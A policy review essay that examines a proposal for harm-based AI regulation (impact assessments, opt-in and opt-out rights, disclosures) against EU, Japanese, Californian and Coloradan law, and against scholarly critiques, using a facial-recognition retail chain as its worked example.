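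Data protection law gives victims more help. BEUC draws on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which an algorithm had rated a woman too unreliable for a phone contract. She asked how it had reached that result, and the company cited trade secrecy. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling answers much of Lu's complaint that German and Austrian courts had let companies limit their explanations to protect trade secrets.

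The same court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people can claim compensation for non-material damage under the GDPR without showing that the damage was serious, though they must still prove that they suffered some. This standard is much less demanding than the one in *TransUnion*, so slight, intangible privacy harms already have a remedy in Europe, at least for people who discover them.

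Physical injury will soon be easier to litigate too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Damage includes medically recognised psychological injury, but privacy violations and discrimination don't count on their own. A teenager could in principle sue the maker of a defective feed for causing diagnosed depression, but probably not for leaving her tired and miserable.

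The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped victims of discrimination wherever national law gave them a claim. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by biased software must therefore rely on existing equality law, and first has to suspect that the software was biased.

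### The postponed duties

The high-risk duties that Lu praised do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Union's omnibus moved this to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI.

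Some products will remain exempt from the new duties even after the postponed dates. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring system before December 2027, it can generally keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The right to an explanation under Article 86 may also be of little use before December 2027, because it depends on classification rules that the omnibus postponed.

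In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the omnibus because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and lawmakers postponed this problem instead of fixing it. She wants lighter duties, whereas Lu wants duties for more systems. Neither can cite results, since no company has yet had to comply with the duties for high-risk systems.

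### Japan

Lu uses Japan as her example of soft law, meaning standards that companies may legally ignore, and calls its approach "ethical activism". She concentrates on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the AI Utilization Guidelines, both from 2019, and on governance guidelines from 2022. Together, these documents cover developers, business users of AI and data providers. They encourage companies to keep logs and to explain decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests.

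Lu particularly values their emphasis on disclosure to investors and the public. The 2022 guidelines encourage companies to publish information about how they govern AI, including risk assessments, alongside their financial reporting. Companies had told the drafters that European institutional investors were already asking for this information. A published assessment could reach people who never thought to ask for one, whereas an explanation helps one rejected applicant after she has requested it.

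Companies can follow as much or as little of Japan's guidelines as they like. Lu expects them to advertise their privacy technology and keep quiet about designs that manipulate customers, which is plausible but rests on reasoning about incentives. The guidelines also don't specify which harms companies should look for or which groups they should consider, and they don't deal with harms that build up across several systems. Lu writes that Japanese innovators often follow ethical standards voluntarily, but she gives no figures on how many companies comply, which would be the best test of whether soft law works.

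Japanese ministries merged the 2019 and 2022 guidelines into new AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, some months before the working paper. The new guidelines are voluntary too. Parliament made a larger change in May 2025 by passing the AI Promotion Act, which created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister, required a national AI plan and directed companies to cooperate with government policy. The Act sets no risk levels or penalties and gives victims no new right to sue.

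For Lu's purposes, the Act's most important provision requires Japan's government to investigate some harms itself. The government must analyse cases in which AI developed or used for improper purposes, or by inappropriate methods, has infringed people's rights and interests, and use what it learns to give companies guidance and advice. But because the provision targets misconduct, the government might never review a feed that does each user a little harm while pursuing an ordinary commercial purpose by accepted methods. Companies can also disregard the advice they receive.

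## The three proposed duties and the responses to them

Lu proposes three duties that would be binding on companies, unlike Japan's guidelines. Companies would have to assess the harm their AI does, let people refuse some uses of it, and disclose the harm they expect or find. Lu's September 2024 working paper gives the details.

### Impact assessments

Lu thinks existing laws and scholarship give too little guidance on what an impact assessment should cover, so she lists eight items. A company would estimate how many people its system affects, check for harm to their privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and consider which groups might suffer most. It would work out how these harms combine with each other and with harms from other companies' systems. It would look for less harmful alternatives, study whether each is feasible, and give reasons for its choice. Finally, it would document its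 training data, algorithms, results and safeguards.

Adding up harms across companies is the most original item and the hardest to carry out. An advertiser knows how often its own system nudges a customer, but not how many other companies are nudging her, and Lu doesn't explain how it would find out. A regulator could gather some of this information from many companies' reports, which is a good reason to require those reports.

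Companies would do the first assessment before release and keep updating it afterwards, because some harms appear only once a system is in use. Each company would also appoint an "algorithmic controller", a staff member responsible for evaluating, documenting and correcting harms. One person would then have the overview that Lu says companies often lack. Lu wants the controller to have power over the other people involved, but she doesn't say whether the controller could stop a release.

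Companies would periodically report to a regulator any applications that involve "significant harms". Lu wants these reports because she thinks European impact assessments get too little outside scrutiny. But her threshold has the weakness she criticises in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a company that judged each small nudge separately would have nothing to report. The threshold would work better if the law measured significance by the total harm to everyone affected.

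### Rights to refuse

An assessment usually considers an average person, so it can miss someone who is unusually vulnerable. Lu would therefore let people decide for themselves about some uses of AI. An opt-in rule requires a company to get a person's agreement before it starts, while an opt-out rule lets it start without asking but requires it to stop if the person objects.

Lu would require opt-in consent for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and the profiling of children. She would also require it for designs that exploit users' vulnerabilities in ways that damage their health, such as feeds that favour cyberbullying. Behavioural advertising and hypernudges, which adapt continually to one person's behaviour, would need only an opt-out. An opt-out is an odd choice for hypernudges, because Lu complains that people don't notice them, and people rarely opt out of something they haven't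 noticed.

Lu proposes an "opt-in right to object" for decisions about jobs, health care, housing, education and court cases. The phrase is confusing, since a right to object is normally an opt-out. An employer would need to know whether it could screen applicants with software unless they objected, or had to ask each of them first.

A company couldn't turn people away, charge them more or give them worse service for refusing. Its notices would have to treat refusal as the default, and it would have to act promptly on opt-out requests. Lu expects refusals to cost companies money and so encourage them to choose less harmful designs.

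### Disclosures

People can't make these choices unless they know about the harm, so Lu's third duty is disclosure. Some disclosures would be simple warnings, such as labels that companies use to warn children and parents about the health effects of a social media feed. Companies would also have to disclose when AI had produced a video or image.

Other disclosures would help people decide whether to opt in or out. Before using AI on someone, a company would tell her how it planned to use her data and what direct and cumulative harm it expected. If she asked for more, it would explain the system's logic and main parameters. It would also tell her how the system affected other members of her group, which she could not learn from her own case.

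Finally, companies would publish summaries of their assessments so that people who aren't customers, such as investors and journalists, could monitor the companies. Lu accepts that companies would still claim trade secrecy. But while a bank could keep its lending model secret, it would still have to reveal that the model wrongly refuses more Black applicants than white ones.

### A shop that scans for shoplifters

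In her essay for general readers, Lu applies all three duties to companies that use facial recognition. These companies would have to assess the system throughout its life, obtain opt-in consent, let people withdraw at any time, and tell customers about the expected harms.

A hypothetical chain has 200 shops, each with 1,000 visitors a day. Cameras compare every face with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and wrongly flag one visitor in 2,000. A shop manager sees a false alarm every other day and may think little of it, but the whole chain has 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. If Black customers make 10 percent of the visits but account for 40 percent of the false alarms, a visit by a Black customer is six times as likely to cause a false alarm as a visit by anyone else.

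An assessment like the one Lu proposes should find both the total and the disparity. The controller could then consider a shorter watchlist or locked cabinets for the most frequently stolen goods. A sign at the door would tell shoppers about the cameras, which Rite Aid never did, and a published summary would let outsiders compare chains.

The opt-in rule is much harder to apply. A shoplifter will not agree to a scan, and the shop can't turn away people who refuse, because Lu's proposal would forbid companies to deny them service. The camera also has to scan a face to check whether that person has agreed. At best, the shop could scan only volunteers by giving them a separate entrance.

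In practice, the opt-in rule would ban this use of facial recognition, although Lu presents her proposals as an alternative to bans. Many people would welcome a ban, but a legislature that wanted to allow the cameras with safeguards would need a security exception, which Lu doesn't offer.

### Procedure instead of bans

Lu calls her approach procedural because it mostly regulates how companies examine and disclose harm, rather than which systems they may build. She argues that a single ban would suit these harms badly because they are hard to measure and vary with the setting. Procedural rules also preserve the benefits of a system that does some harm, and the resulting reports could help legislators write better substantive rules later, perhaps including bans.

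Lu also favors individual rights because she thinks they are more likely to be adopted, given that several states are already moving that way. She concedes that banning or restricting harmful applications would ideally protect people better, but she expects strong resistance from industry in the United States.

The working paper proposes no liability rule. Lu says only that later reforms could consider "more radical changes in areas such as tort law, remedies, and more". Lu's later abstract lists the same three duties, still calls the approach procedural and doesn't mention liability.

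This leaves victims with no new right to compensation. A shopper whom the chain's guards wrongly accused could learn the system's error rate, and she might use the company's assessment as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit, if a court recognised her injury at all. But that possibility gives the company a reason to write a less candid assessment. A liability rule could counter this, for example by treating a missing or dishonest assessment as evidence of negligence.

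### California and Colorado

Lu praised a 2023 draft of California's rules on automated decisions as "progressive". The draft included rights to opt out of facial recognition, emotion assessment, behavioural advertising, the profiling of workers and students, and the use of personal information to train automated systems.

California's final regulations, approved in September 2025, are much narrower. They let people opt out of automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision. The regulations also drop the separate opt-outs for behavioural advertising and AI training. The remaining opt-out therefore mostly addresses unfair decisions, which discrimination law already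 covers in part, while the rights against subtler harms to privacy and autonomy have largely disappeared.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), and cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy act. The chain of shops would probably have to assess the risks of its cameras, because California treats biometric identification as sensitive. But the rules would give shoppers no right to opt out, since a guard decides whom to stop and the decision isn't about a loan, a home, schooling, work or medical treatment.

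Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to Lu's first proposal. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and to assess those systems every year. The Act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement less than three weeks later.

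The new law removes both the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the legislature acted after critics complained that such obligations would stifle innovation. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the new regime "lighter-touch". Companies must still tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and give them more information if the outcome is unfavourable. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

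Colorado has thus kept versions of Lu's second and third duties but not the first, which she considers the starting point. A woman rejected for a job will learn that software influenced the decision. But the employer no longer has to find out how many other women the software rejected, so it may not be able to tell her whether the software tends to reject women.

Colorado's law cancels contract terms that would make one company cover the cost of another's discriminatory conduct, according to Holland & Knight (2026). For example, a software vendor can't use its contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. Lu's working paper does not include this liability rule.

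The law takes effect on the same day as California's rules, but its detailed regulations were still in draft in late October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final regulations and the start of the new obligations, and objected that the state had published no figures on compliance costs. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

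### Is this still risk regulation?

Lu's article came out only in January 2026. It doesn't seem to have drawn a full-length reply, and later works that cite it are hard to find. According to Lu's CV, the Legal Theory Blog rated the article "Highly Recommended", and in November 2025 she spoke to the National Conference of State Legislatures about harm-based legislation for AI agents. The objections that follow bear on her proposals but were not written in response to her.

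Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation raises doubts about how new the proposal is. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, which differ in how they hold companies accountable. In her summary for Lawfare, she warns that choosing risk regulation means choosing to develop and use AI. She borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin to describe the tendency to improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. Kaminski wants regulators to move beyond their narrow focus on impact assessments, or at least add other tools.

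Lu's first duty is an impact assessment, and one of her eight items requires companies to assess "cumulative risks". Forecasting harm before release means estimating risk, even if a statute uses another term for it. Unlike the AI Act, her proposal has no exempt low-risk tier and requires every company to look for actual harm after release. These changes improve risk regulation more than they replace it.

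Kaminski's other point is harder for Lu to answer, because Lu's list of alternatives doesn't include going without the system, just as it didn't include keeping the bank's loan officers. Under American environmental law, a federal agency that plans a dam has to compare it with not building one. If Lu borrowed that requirement, the chain of shops would have to compare its cameras with having no facial recognition.

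### The case for stronger rules

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that audits and assessments don't amount to meaningful accountability. Their article appeared in the same issue of the *Florida Law Review* as Lu's. They want legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, which would give companies a stronger incentive to behave well. They also argue that relying on individual choice neglects power and collective well-being, and that lawmakers should ask whether some systems should exist at all.

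If the retail chain assesses its cameras, finds the sixfold disparity, explains why the alternatives are too expensive, and publishes everything, it may have complied with Lu's assessment and disclosure duties while its guards go on stopping innocent Black customers. Only the opt-in rule would end the stops, because it would in effect ban the system. An enforceable limit on false matches for each racial group would let the chain keep an accurate system but force it to switch off an inaccurate one.

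Lu would reply that procedural rules come first because they supply the evidence for such limits, and because industry would resist anything stronger. Colorado's experience weakens the second reason. Companies and their allies attacked the procedural duties too, and the legislature repealed the assessments before they had produced any evidence. Lu was right that states would be more willing to adopt individual rights, but *Against AI Half Measures* expresses the least confidence in that part of her proposal.

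Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog criticise individual control more directly in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (2024), which Lu cites. They argue that people can't manage their privacy across so many organisations, and often give up control even when doing so hurts them. They would put more of the burden on the organisations that hold the data.

A rough calculation supports Solove and Hartzog. If someone received five notices a day and spent three minutes on each, she would spend about 91 hours a year reading them. Each notice is a small burden that becomes serious through repetition, much like the harms Lu wants to prevent. Opting out also would not protect her from inferences that companies draw from other people's data.

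Lu acknowledges that people struggle to judge intangible harms and want the benefits that come with them, and that companies dislike admitting harm. She answers that the rights don't depend on everyone reading every notice, because people who care about civil rights would use them and companies would improve their products to keep those customers. That could work for a shopping app with many competitors, but is much less likely to help a tenant or a job applicant, who can't easily go elsewhere.

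### Chatbots and the cost of compliance

Lu's duties suit a system with one use better than a chatbot with thousands. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers developed many regulatory tools for task-specific AI, and that these tools rely on assumptions about how such systems work. A hospital can count the patients its risk score affects and change what the score predicts, but a chatbot's developer can't list everyone its answers will affect or find a single prediction target that covers good legal advice, safe medical advice and fair hiring. Lu's requirement to keep assessing a system after release would help, as would putting duties on the companies that apply a chatbot to a particular task.

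Other critics worry that special duties for AI will discourage useful systems. LawAI warns that restricting automated decisions because of bias can mean going back to human decision-makers, who have their own biases, and losing speed, savings and perhaps accuracy. It also warns that chatbots may refuse to discuss sensitive subjects if the rules are too strict or liability is unclear.

Lu answers that her rules let companies keep beneficial systems and make them safer. But she admits that the costs of her framework need further research, including a comparison of harms and benefits. Small organisations would pay more per user. If an assessment cost $50,000, a platform with ten million users would pay half a cent per user, while a clinic with 500 patients would pay $100 per patient and might give up a useful diagnostic tool. Lu's eight items do not vary with an organisation's size. Exempting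 small organisations would help the clinic, but it would also exempt thousands of small apps whose tracking data, once a broker combines it, causes the kind of harm Lu most wants the law to catch.
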